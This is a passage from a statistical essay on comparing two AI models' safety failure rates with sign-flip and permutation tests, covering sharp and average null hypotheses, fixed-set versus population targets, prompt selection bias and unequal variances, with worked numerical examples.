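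Freedman and Lane suggest dividing the same 584 people in other ways, such as by handedness, by the first letter of their surname or on a whim. About a quarter of all possible divisions produce a larger gap in acceptance rates than the division by sex does. Most of these divisions could not have affected admissions, so the gap of four points is unremarkable, and an investigator may reasonably attribute it to chance. On this reading the p-value is "simply a descriptive statistic" that shows where the real data fall in a list of comparable data sets. A very small value would mean that the division by sex was unlike most others. Freedman and Lane would take that as a sign that there is something real to study, and would follow it with an experiment or a model of the process.

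They also include sign changes in an example with 28 houses in Erie, Pennsylvania, which tests whether the number of bathrooms helps predict a house's price once its taxes and living space are known. The analyst can shuffle the prediction errors among the houses or, if the errors are more spread out for some houses than for others, reverse their signs arbitrarily.

The same reading works for the 200 prompts. We can arbitrarily label one answer to each prompt "left" and the other "right". Of all the ways to do this, 2.3% produce a gap of at least six points between left and right, so sorting the answers by model is unusual in producing a gap that large. *Statistics without probability* (Vokey, 1998) likewise defends significance as a statement about how atypical the data are relative to some set, without reference to a population.

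This leaves the choice of the set to the analyst, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the analyst ignores the pairing and considers every way to divide the 400 answers into two groups of 200. The observed gap is still six points, but about 9% of these divisions produce one at least as large. No chance mechanism makes one set correct. Keeping the two answers to each prompt together seems more sensible, because prompts differ in difficulty, but that is a judgement about which data sets are comparable. Freedman and Lane accept this kind of judgement. They write that an investigator who wants to allow for the applicants' qualifications should compare the division by sex only with divisions that match it on qualifications.

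This interpretation also doesn't justify the usual 5% threshold, which is a limit on the false-rejection rate. It adds little to the 18-to-6 split. With deterministic models and a fixed list, I expect to learn more from reading the 24 discordant answers than from the p-value.

The usual alternative is to imagine a population from which the data might have come. Freedman and Lane call this imagined population a "fantasy world" that is often harder to understand than the original problem, and they trace the idea to a 1922 paper by Fisher. Zhang and Zhao quote Fisher's warning in the same paper that every practical statistician must frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?"

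### Adding real coin tosses

An evaluator who wants a firmer basis for the test can physically randomize part of the comparison, most easily the order of the runs. Both models answer every prompt, but a coin toss decides which goes first on each one. The toss randomly assigns the models to slots, as the fixed-score version of the sharp null requires.

Suppose that A and B are identical, that the evaluator runs all of A's prompts before any of B's, and that the provider tightens its content filter in between, which lowers the chance of failure on every prompt from 15% to 9%. The sign-flip test will then reject at the 5% threshold in about 40% of such evaluations. If the evaluator instead runs each prompt on one model before the change and on the other after it, and tosses a coin for each prompt to decide which model goes first, the rejection rate falls to 5% or less.

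Random order makes it harder to run each model in one efficient batch. It also requires that the runs not affect one another, for example through a shared memory of earlier conversations. Zhang and Zhao treat the absence of such effects as part of the sharp null, so these effects alone could cause a rejection. Random order adds nothing when the models are fully deterministic, because their scores don't depend on the slot.

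Evaluators can also shuffle the answers before grading and hide the models' names. This takes little effort and protects against drift in a grader's standards, but it can't correct for differences that arose earlier, such as a filter that was active only while B was running. Drawing the prompts at random from a larger bank doesn't randomly assign models, but it does support conclusions about the whole bank. The risk is that a rare but serious type of request gets only one or two prompts.

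The design closest to a drug trial gives **each prompt to only one model**, chosen at random. The outcome on the other model is then missing, and the test fills it in using the sharp null, as it does for patients. This leaves something to infer even when the models are deterministic, but only because the evaluator has chosen not to look at half of the answers. The design also makes a difference between the models much harder to detect. If each model in the 200-prompt example received 100 of the prompts, A would fail 15 on average and B would fail 9. That split gives a p-value of about 0.28, compared with 0.023 when both models answer every prompt.

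Randomly assigning each prompt to only one model is a poor choice when the second model can answer the same prompt for a few cents. It makes more sense when a prompt can be used only once. A live user brings a request to one model, and a human tester who has spent an hour trying to break A will use what they learned when they test B.

The method of assignment matters when such studies have few units, as they may. With eight testers, the evaluator could assign exactly four to each model, which allows 70 assignments, or toss a separate coin for each tester, which allows 256. Hemerik and Goeman simulated an experiment of this size with a large treatment effect, leaving out the two assignments that give everyone the same treatment. At a 5% threshold, the test detected the effect 97% of the time with balanced assignment and 93% with separate coins. At 1%, it never detected the effect with balanced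 assignment, because the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, but it detected the effect 70% of the time with separate coins. An evaluator who needs a strict threshold because they are testing many hazard categories might therefore prefer separate coins. The evaluator has to choose the method before collecting data, since the test must use the assignments that could actually have occurred.

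## Equal on average over this set, or over a population of prompts

A developer may accept that two models fail on different prompts and still want to know which fails less often overall. This question is about the average prompt effect, so the null hypothesis must also be about an average. The developer can average over the prompts in the set or over the population of prompts the set is meant to represent, and the two averages can differ.

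### The two average nulls

In terms of the prompt effects $\tau_i$, the **fixed-set average null** is

$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i = 0 .$$

This hypothesis is about the *n* listed prompts and no others. For the other hypothesis, suppose that the prompts are independent random draws from a wider population, such as all the requests that users will send next year. The **population average null** is

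$$\mu_\tau = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i] = 0 ,$$

where the expectation runs over that population.

The sharp null implies the fixed-set average null, because if every effect is zero, their average is zero. But the average can also be zero when individual effects are not, as in the earlier example where the discordant prompts split 12 to 12. The sharp null for the set also does not imply that the models are equal on average over the population, since two models can behave identically on 200 prompts and differ on others.

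The null hypothesis that two models have equal average failure rates over this set of prompts doesn't imply that they have equal averages over the population, or vice versa. Suppose A's failure rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's on role-play prompts and 10 points lower on coding prompts. In a set with 100 of each, the average difference is zero. But if 70% of the population is role-play and the rest is coding, A's average failure rate over the population is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points higher than B's. If the population is instead half role-play and half coding, the population difference is zero, but a random draw of 200 prompts will contain exactly 100 of each only about 6% of the time. In a draw with 110 role-play prompts, A's average failure rate is one point higher than B's.

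Statisticians who analyse experiments distinguish the average effect on the people in the study from the average effect in the population they came from. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), a paper on the links between machine learning and survey sampling, calls both sensible targets, but warns that a confidence interval for one may not cover the other at its stated rate, because the estimate's variance differs between the two.

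### The variance of the average difference

Suppose the evaluator runs each model *R* times on each prompt. (In the sign-flip procedure, *R* was the number of coin-toss repetitions. From here on it is the number of runs.) Let $d_i$ be A's mean score on prompt *i* minus B's. Then

$$d_i = \tau_i + e_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is run-to-run noise with an average of zero. Write $v_i$ for the variance of a single A run on that prompt plus the variance of a single B run. If the runs are independent, the variance of $e_i$ is $v_i/R$. With 0/1 scores and failure probabilities $p_i$ for A and $q_i$ for B, $v_i = p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)$.

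When the target is the fixed set, the $\tau_i$ are constants and only the noise varies:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d \mid \text{set}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{R} = \frac{\bar v}{nR},$$

with $\bar v$ the average of the $v_i$. When the target is the population, the prompts are random too. A different draw would have contained different effects, and these have a variance of their own, $\sigma_\tau^2$. The law of total variance states that the variance of $d_i$ is the variance of its expected value plus the average of its variance around that value. Averaging over *n* independent prompts then gives

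$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_\tau^2 + \frac{v}{R}\right),$$

where *v* is the population average of the $v_i$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for the score of one model, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to the difference between two. *Inference with weights* (2025) describes the same step for experiments in general, where moving from the sample to the population adds variance from quantities that the analyst had previously held fixed.

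More runs shrink only the second term. In the 200-prompt example, the differences have a variance of about 0.116. Suppose half of this variance comes from variation in the prompt effects and half from run-to-run noise. The standard errors, in percentage points, would then be as follows.

| Runs per model and prompt | Fixed set | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
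| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 |

With five runs, a gap of three points would be 3.9 standard errors from zero for the fixed set, but only 1.6 for the population of prompts. The evaluator could be almost certain that B is safer on these 200 prompts and still be unsure which model is safer on the next 200. Only adding more prompts would reduce that uncertainty.

A bank of prompts falls between the two cases. If the evaluator draws *n* prompts at random without repeats from a bank of *N* and wants to estimate the average over the bank, the spread of the effects adds less to the variance, because the draw already covers part of the bank. Survey statisticians multiply the term for that spread by $1 - n/N$, the finite-population correction. For 200 prompts out of 10,000, the factor is 0.98, so the result is nearly the same as for a population. If the evaluator runs the whole bank, the factor is zero, which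 leaves the fixed-set formula.

### One run per prompt cannot separate the two parts

Most evaluators run each prompt once. The 200-prompt example then has 18 differences of +1, six of −1 and 176 of zero. The standard error for the average difference over the population of prompts is 2.4 points. Two very different pairs of models could have produced these counts.

In the first pair, both models are deterministic, so the fixed-set standard error is zero, and all the variance comes from the spread of the prompt effects.

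In the second pair, A fails 67% of the time and B 61% on 30 difficult prompts. On the other 170, A fails 6% of the time and B never fails. The prompt effect is six points on every prompt, so its spread is zero. On average, this pair also produces 12 prompts that both models fail, 18 that only A fails and six that only B fails. But here all of the variance is run-to-run noise, and the fixed-set standard error is 2.4 points.

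With one run per prompt, the evaluator observes only the sum $\tau_i + e_i$ and can't separate the two terms. The population standard error is still easy to estimate because it depends only on the total variance of the $d_i$. The fixed-set standard error is harder because it depends on how that variance splits between $\tau_i$ and $e_i$, so the evaluator can say only that it lies between 0 and about 2.4 points. Using the population standard error in its place won't understate the uncertainty, but may greatly overstate it.

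A second run solves the problem, because the variation in a model's scores on the same prompt gives an estimate of $v_i$. The evaluator averages these estimates, divides by *R* and subtracts the result from the observed variance of the $d_i$. The remainder is an estimate of $\sigma_\tau^2$, although it can be negative in a small evaluation.

### How large the two parts are in practice

The published measurements come mostly from capability benchmarks, which score whether answers are correct.

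*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, names the two targets **benchmark accuracy**, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, and **generalized accuracy**, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those on the list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the work in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

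On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. Some pairs of models therefore "may have significantly different benchmark accuracy but not generalized accuracy", according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. The summary also covers the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt n$. As the formulas above imply, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

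Two tasks can have equal average scores but differ in how much scores vary between repeated runs and between questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated answers to the same question, but their scores varied more between questions. An evaluator estimating performance on new questions would therefore gain less from repeated runs on the table problems than on the logic problems.

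Keller and colleagues estimate these parts with a generalized linear mixed model, which assigns every model an ability and every question a difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws. This narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy further but requires more assumptions about the questions.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts for code. They gave 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode to 16 models, using two prompt templates and five runs per template, for a total of 15,840 runs. They found that treating the 495 results for one model and template as independent trials gives a confidence interval about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

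Both errors arise because, in the typical model, differences between problems account for 74.4% of the variance of a single run, and run-to-run noise accounts for the other 25.6%.

- For new problems, five runs on one problem are worth far less than five runs on five problems. The true variance is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4.0 times the pooled one, so the interval should be about twice as wide.
- For the fixed set, only the 25.6% is noise. The pooled variance is 1/0.256, or about 3.9 times too large, so the interval should be about half as wide.

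With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Unlimited repeat runs would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. This seems to conflict with the 74.4%, but Wang measured *differences* between models, while the 74.4% concerns the score of one model. A question that is hard for both models adds to the spread of each model's scores but cancels when the analyst subtracts them. This leaves the spread of the prompt effects, which is smaller when the same questions are hard for both models. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also matters. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a low temperature of 0.3. On one coding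 benchmark, Wang found that the choice of questions was the main source of noise at 0.2, and run-to-run variation was the main source at 0.8. Repeated runs therefore probably help a paired comparison at ordinary temperatures more than the 14% suggests.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with three runs per prompt and a mean failure rate of 14.4%. Of the prompt-model pairs, 81.7% had no failures. If every pair had failed 14.4% of the time, only about 63% would have had no failures in three runs. A small group of prompts therefore produced most of the failures, and on several of them a model failed all three times. This suggests that differences between prompts matter a great deal for a single model's failure rate. How much they matter for the difference between two models depends on whether the models tend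 to fail on the same prompts, which can't be determined from these figures. Three runs can also miss rare failures, since a model that fails a prompt 10% of the time will pass all three runs 73% of the time.

### Which target evaluators should use

In a paper written at Anthropic, Miller asks evaluators to suppose that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. On this view, an evaluation is meant to measure a skill, and the questions are only a means of doing so. Chandrahas takes the same view in the paper on the evalci library.

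Wang defends it with an example. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to a given question. A gets 50 right and B gets 52. Either model's score would vary by about five from one random set of questions to another, so Wang concludes that B is not reliably better, even though repeating these 100 questions would give the same scores. Wang holds that in most evaluations "we care about the underlying ability", but allows exceptions where the listed questions themselves matter, such as a driving test with a published list of questions or a set of important open problems.

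Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, treats the fixed set as the right target for more purposes, including reporting results on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed collection of items, and "comparing two models on the same problems". Ye argues that anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so the differences between problems are not sampling noise. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its score is the same every time, yet the population formula gives it the largest standard error that a pass/fail score can have. Ye accepts the population target for broader questions, such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

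Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat a large bank of questions as fixed for a more practical reason. They want to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole bank by asking only some of the questions, and the only randomness in their calculation is in which questions the evaluator asks. They don't assume the bank is a random draw from a population, because curated banks often include adversarial and unusual cases and "need not represent a superpopulation of user queries". *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) extends their method for scientists who want to draw conclusions about a wider population. It accounts separately for the uncertainty from seeing only part of the bank and the uncertainty from the bank itself being a sample.

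The papers disagree most about comparing two models on the same prompts. Ye lists this comparison among the uses of the fixed set, while Miller, in the formula for paired differences, treats it as a question about the population. Miller and Wang have the better case when a developer is choosing a model to release, because users will send prompts that are not on any list. Ye is right about what repeating the evaluation would involve, but the developer will not be repeating it.

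The objection from Wu and colleagues is harder to answer. The term $\sigma_\tau^2/n$ measures the variation that comes from drawing prompts at random. If nobody drew the prompts at random, adding this term widens the interval without making it an interval for any known population. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data, for which they took the most recent problems rather than a random sample, and they call the population reading "an idealisation".

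A population interval, which treats the prompts as randomly drawn, is still useful as a minimum test for extending a gap to other prompts. If the gap is unclear even under that assumption, the results don't support extending it. Even if it is clear, the evaluator still has to argue that the listed prompts resemble the ones that matter.

### Where safety prompts come from

That argument is hard to make for safety prompts. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviews 144 open datasets for evaluating and improving the safety of language models. People, usually the researchers who published the dataset, wrote 70 of them by hand. Researchers created another 26 by filling templates with different words or phrases, which produces groups of closely related prompts. Others sampled and altered existing data, or had a language model expand a short list. In one case, Llama-70b-chat turned a small set of cyberattack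 instructions into 1,000 prompts. None of these methods draws prompts at random from the requests that a deployed model will receive.

Developers also choose prompts because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes safety evaluations that the company built around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". These prompts can reveal differences between models that would all pass an easier set. However, the scores can't be read directly as failure rates in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent average traffic.

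The same document gives an example of results that differ between the two targets. In simulated conversations with difficult users, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant, by a statistically significant margin. When OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. Both findings can be true, because a model can be worse on a set of difficult conversations and no worse on the ones people usually have. But the second finding doesn't prove that the models are equal, because serious failures may be too rare in ordinary traffic for an experiment to detect a change. OpenAI plans to investigate the discrepancy.

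### Prompts chosen because one model failed

Suppose a tester attacks model A, keeps only the prompts that worked, and sends them to model B. A failed on every prompt in this set, so each prompt B passes counts against A, and none can count against B. Once B passes six, the sign-flip test gives a p-value of at most 2/64, or 0.031. The test can reject even if A and B are copies of the same model, because the tester kept the runs in which A happened to fail and did not do the same for B. Swapping the labels therefore changes the distribution of the data.

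The tester removes this bias by discarding the runs used to select the prompts and running both models again on the chosen prompts. If A and B have the same failure probability on every prompt, their new scores are exchangeable, and the test is again valid for the prompts in the set.

The gap in fresh runs may still not carry over to other prompts. For example, A and B could be equally safe overall on a hypothetical bank of 10,000 prompts.

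| Share of the bank | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Each model fails 10% of the time across the bank. The tester runs A once on every prompt and keeps the 1,000 or so that it fails. The expected results are:

| Comparison | A's failures | B's failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected prompts, with A's original runs | 1,000 | 305 | 69.5 points |
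| 1,000 selected prompts, with fresh runs | 345 | 305 | 4 points |
| All 10,000 prompts, with fresh runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Most of the original gap came from reusing A's unlucky runs. The remaining four points are a real difference on the selected set, which contains more of the prompts on which A is the weaker model. The null hypothesis of equal averages is therefore false for this set but true for the population. With fresh runs, the sign-flip test would reject in about half of such evaluations, and those rejections would be correct for this set.

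A short calculation shows what determines the size of the remaining gap. A prompt enters the set with probability $p_i$, A's chance of failing it, so the expected gap in fresh runs is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(p_i - q_i)]}{\mathbb{E}[p_i]} = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i]} .$$

The second form holds when the two models' failure probabilities have the same average and the same spread over the bank, as they do here. The prompt effects are ±0.2 on a fifth of the bank and zero on the rest, so $\sigma_\tau^2$ is 0.008. Dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 0.04. The spread in prompt effects therefore both widens the population interval and tilts a selected set. If the two models had the same failure probability on each prompt, $\sigma_\tau^2$ would be zero and so would the tilt.

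Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found such a tilt in older language models. They took four sets of language-understanding questions and used an algorithm to remove those that were easy for a chosen model, the adversary, repeating this with 18 adversaries. Scores fell for nearly every model they tested, but they fell further for a model built on the same pretrained model as the adversary. The tested models were trained separately from the adversaries, so reused results cannot explain the larger drop. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The remaining scores were so close that a few questions could change the ranking. These are again capability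 data, but the mechanism does not depend on scoring answers as correct.

The pattern matters for safety because developers often compare a new model with its predecessor on prompts that earlier models failed. Such a set probably favours the new model, even when developers run both models again. This makes the self-harm result for GPT-5.6 Sol more worrying, because the new model did worse on a kind of set that should, if anything, have favoured it.

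Testing on a second set of prompts, chosen in another way, gives some idea of how strongly the choice of prompts favors the newer model. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as wrong, and also on a set it describes as representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on both sets. If selection strongly favored the newer model, the improvement should have been larger on the flagged conversations, so selection probably explains little of this gain.

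An evaluator who collects failures from both models to avoid the tilt can still be misled, depending on how the failures are collected. Suppose that A always fails 2,000 prompts in a bank of 10,000 and B always fails 200 others. If the evaluator stops after finding 100 failures of each model, each model fails exactly half the prompts in the resulting set. The fixed-set average null is then true by construction, although A fails ten times as often as B across the bank. If the evaluator instead tries 1,000 random prompts on each model and keeps the failures, the set will contain about 200 failures of A and 20 of B. A then has the higher failure rate on the set, as it does across the bank, but the gap is exaggerated, at about 82 percentage points on the set compared with 18 across the bank.

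## What goes wrong when the test is read as a test of averages

The sign-flip test guarantees a false-rejection rate of at most 5% only for the sharp null. It may still reject a true average null about 5% of the time. In a large prompt set, whether it does depends on the variance of the average difference under the coin tosses.

### The variance in the coin tosses

Hold the scores fixed and toss the coins. Write $\varepsilon_i$ for the coin on prompt *i*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The relabelled average is $\frac{1}{n}\sum \varepsilon_i d_i$. Each term averages zero over the tosses and has variance $d_i^2$. The coins are independent, so the variances add up:

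$$V_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 .$$

Ding derives the same formula for experiments on matched pairs. In the 200-prompt example, each of the 24 discordant prompts contributes 1 to the sum, so the flip variance is 24/40,000, or 0.0006. Its square root is 2.4 percentage points. With many prompts, the relabelled averages roughly follow a normal distribution, and the test rejects at the 5% level when the observed average difference exceeds about 1.96 times that square root.

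To see whether this is the right yardstick, split each difference into the prompt effect and run-to-run noise, $d_i = \tau_i + e_i$, as in the previous section. The noise has variance $v_i/R$, so the expected value of $d_i^2$ is $\tau_i^2 + v_i/R$. On a fixed set of prompts, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{flip}}] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{R} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^2 .$$

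The first term is the true variance of the average difference when the target is the fixed set. The second term is extra variance from real differences between the models on individual prompts, which the coin-toss calculation counts as chance. If the fixed-set average null is true but some prompt effects are nonzero, the flip variance is too large on average, and in a large set the test is conservative.

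If the prompts are independent draws from a population, the spread of the prompt effects is part of the true variance. The expected flip variance is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{flip}}] = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_\tau^2 + \frac{v}{R} + \mu_\tau^2\right).$$

Under the population average null, $\mu_\tau$ is zero, so what remains is exactly the true variance. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the false-rejection rate then approaches 5% as the number of draws grows, even if the differences are not symmetric around zero. The only other condition is that the differences have finite variance.

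A simple formula gives the size of the error in large samples. Let *r* be the standard error implied by the relabelling, divided by the true one. The test then rejects a true average null with probability

$$2\,\Phi(-1.96\,r),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. An *r* of 1 gives 5%. If the implied standard error is twice the true one, the rate falls to about 0.01%, and if it is half the true one, the rate rises to 33%.

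### Two models with opposite weaknesses

Suppose A and B each answer 200 fixed prompts once. On 100 of them, A violates the policy with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. On the other 100, the probabilities are reversed. Each model violates the policy half the time on average, so the fixed-set average null is true, but the sharp null is false on every prompt because the two models' probabilities always differ.

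| | Variance on one prompt | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise (the true value) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | √(0.18/200) = 0.030 |
| Squared prompt effect (the surplus) | 0.8² = 0.64 | |
| Total in the coin tosses | 0.82 | √(0.82/200) = 0.064 |

The ratio *r* is 2.13, and the formula gives a rejection rate of about 3 in 100,000. A nominal 5% test would have rejected far more often if A and B had been identical. Their failure probabilities differ by 80 percentage points on every prompt, and this difference makes the test *less* likely to reject the hypothesis that the probabilities are equal on every prompt.

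The same surplus that makes a test of averages almost never raise a false alarm also makes it miss real differences. Suppose A's average failure rate on this list were nine points higher than B's, with about the same noise. An evaluator who knew the true standard error of three points would detect the gap about 85% of the time, while the sign-flip test would detect it about 12% of the time.

Neyman's test for paired data doesn't solve this. It measures the spread of the differences around their observed average rather than around zero, and the two spreads are almost the same when that average is close to zero. The prompt effects still contribute to the spread, and Ding notes that Neyman's variance estimate is too large in paired experiments unless the effect is the same in every pair.

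Suppose instead that the 200 prompts are independent draws from a population in which half the prompts are of each kind. The true standard error is then 0.064, because the mix of prompts would vary from sample to sample, and the test rejects at close to its stated rate. The p-value is the same in both situations, so it is far too large for a test of the average over the list and about right for a test of the average over the population.

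### Why pass/fail scores on independently drawn prompts are safe

For 0/1 scores on independently drawn prompts, the test does better than "about right". With one run per model, the difference on a randomly drawn prompt can only be +1, 0 or −1, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i] = P(d_i = 1) - P(d_i = -1).$$

If A and B have the same failure rate over the population, the expected difference is zero, so +1 and −1 are equally likely. The distribution of the difference is then symmetric around zero, and it is symmetric only if the failure rates are equal. The five-step proof for the sharp null needed only independent differences with symmetric distributions, so it also applies here. The false-rejection rate is therefore at most 5% for any number of prompts, even though the models may behave very differently on individual prompts.

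If the prompts in the 200-prompt example were independent random draws, the p-value of 0.023 is also valid evidence that A and B have different failure rates across the population of prompts. Because A failed alone more often than B did, the result also justifies the claim that A's failure rate is higher.

The argument fails for a fixed list of prompts, because each prompt then has its own distribution. In the case of opposite weaknesses, +1 is 81 times as likely as −1 on half the prompts, and the reverse is true on the other half. The test was conservative in that case even though the scores were pass/fail. The argument also fails if the evaluator averages several runs per prompt, because the differences can then take intermediate values, and a zero average no longer implies symmetry.

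### Rare severe harm and frequent mild harm

With graded scores, the test can go badly wrong in the other direction. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 prompts at random from a population and grades harm from 0 to 10. Model A scores 10 on 1% of the prompts in the population, model B scores 1 on a different 10%, and each scores 0 on all other prompts. The expected harm is 0.1 per prompt for each model, so the null hypothesis of equal population averages is true.

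The result depends mostly on whether any of A's dangerous prompts are among the 50.

| Prompts on which A scores 10 | Probability | What the sign-flip test does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | Rejects if B scores 1 on at least six prompts |
| One | 30.6% | Practically never rejects |
| Two | 7.6% | Practically never rejects |
| Three or more | 1.4% | Practically never rejects |

The first row has probability $0.99^{50}$ = 0.605. In that case every nonzero difference is −1, so the p-value is $2/2^K$, where *K* is the number of prompts on which B scores 1. It is 0.0625 for five such prompts and 0.031 for six. Given that none of the 50 is one of A's dangerous prompts, each has a chance of 0.10/0.99, or 0.101, of being one of B's. The probability of at least six is then 39.3%. The test therefore rejects with probability

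$$0.605 \times 0.393 \approx 0.24 .$$

In the other rows, a single score of 10 is usually larger than all the other differences combined. With one such score and five of B's mild failures, the differences add up to 5. Every relabelling gives a total of at least 5 in absolute value, so p is 1. The test can find A more harmful only if A scores 10 on six or more prompts, which is extremely unlikely. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects about 24% of the time, and nearly always concludes that B is the more harmful model.

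This can happen because the flip variance is correct for drawn prompts only on average over many evaluations, and an evaluator runs just one. The average squared difference is 0.01 × 100 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.1, of which A's rare failures contribute 1.0. In the 60% of evaluations that contain none of these failures, the flip variance is typically about 11 times too small. In most of the others, it is too large.

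The sharp null is false, so all of these rejections are correct. The mistake is to conclude from them that B does more harm on average. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn about such errors of direction, in which an analyst reports a difference in means with the wrong sign. They can easily happen here. If A scored 10 on 2% of prompts instead of 1%, it would do twice as much harm as B on average. An analyst who read the test this way would still declare B more harmful about 15% of the time, and would almost never declare A more harmful.

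This kind of error is worrying for a safety evaluator because the 10s might be working instructions for a weapon and the 1s mildly inappropriate jokes. With pass/fail scores, the test would correctly show that B fails more often, but those scores don't record how severe each failure is.

Adding prompts lowers the false-rejection rate slowly. The rate depends on how many of A's rare, severe failures the sample is likely to contain. A sample of 50 prompts contains 0.5 on average, while a sample of 500 contains five, which lowers the rate to between 8% and 9%.

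The result for fixed sets can also fail in small samples. Suppose that on each of 50 fixed prompts, A has a 1% chance of scoring 10 and B has a 10% chance of scoring 1. Every prompt effect is zero, so the flip variance has no surplus. The test rejects about 23% of the time, by almost the same calculation as before. The test is conservative for the fixed-set average null only when there are enough prompts for the normal approximation to work.

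### Shuffling runs that are not paired

Sometimes the two models haven't answered the same prompts. An evaluator may have 1,000 graded runs of A from months of monitoring but only 100 of B, because B is newer. The usual randomization test then pools all 1,100 scores, repeatedly shuffles the model labels, and compares the observed difference in means with the differences after shuffling. Fisher used this unpaired test in his comparison of Englishmen and Frenchmen. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

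Suppose the runs are independent and the expected scores are equal, but A's scores have variance 1 and B's have variance 4. The true variance of the difference in means is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} = \frac{1}{1000} + \frac{4}{100} = 0.041 .$$

A shuffled group of 100 contains, on average, about 91 runs of A and nine of B. Its mean is therefore much steadier than the mean of 100 real runs of B. In large samples, both shuffled groups have the variance of the whole pool, which is (1,000 × 1 + 100 × 4)/1,100, or 1.27. Multiplying this by 1/1,000 + 1/100 gives

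$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A} = \frac{1}{100} + \frac{4}{1000} = 0.014 .$$

Shuffling in effect swaps the sample sizes, so it gives a standard error of 0.118 when it should be 0.202. The ratio *r* is 0.58, so a nominal 5% test of equal means rejects about 25% of the time.

The test can also reject too rarely. If the 1,000 runs had variance 4 and the 100 runs had variance 1, it would reject less than once in 1,000 evaluations. Ding simulated an experiment of this kind, in which 70 of 100 units received a treatment that made outcomes more variable and raised them slightly on average. Over 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected 70 times and Fisher's 8 times.

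Chung and Romano show that, for a difference in means, the shuffled and true variances match only if the groups are equally large or the scores are equally variable. With 550 runs of each model, the problem in this example would disappear. Equal group sizes don't solve the problem for a difference in medians, because these variances differ unless the models' score distributions are equally dense around the median.

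Ritzwoller and colleagues point out that the false rejection rate can approach 100% as the smaller group becomes a smaller share of the data and its scores become relatively more variable. They also tried the test on the logarithms of earnings for about 50,000 people in the United States. They shifted the figures so that men and women had the same average, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 people with different proportions of men. The ordinary shuffling test rejected too often, and did so even more after they artificially reduced the variance of the women's earnings.

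Pass/fail scores avoid this problem too, for a different reason. A 0/1 score with failure rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so models with equal failure rates also have equal variances, and the sizes of the two groups then don't matter in large samples. This applies only to the hypothesis that the rates are equal. Wu and Ding (2020) point out in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* that other hypotheses about averages don't guarantee equal variances. For example, a new model might fail 5% of the time while its two predecessors fail 0% and 10% of the time. The new model's rate equals the average of the other two, but all three variances differ.

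### Dividing by the standard error

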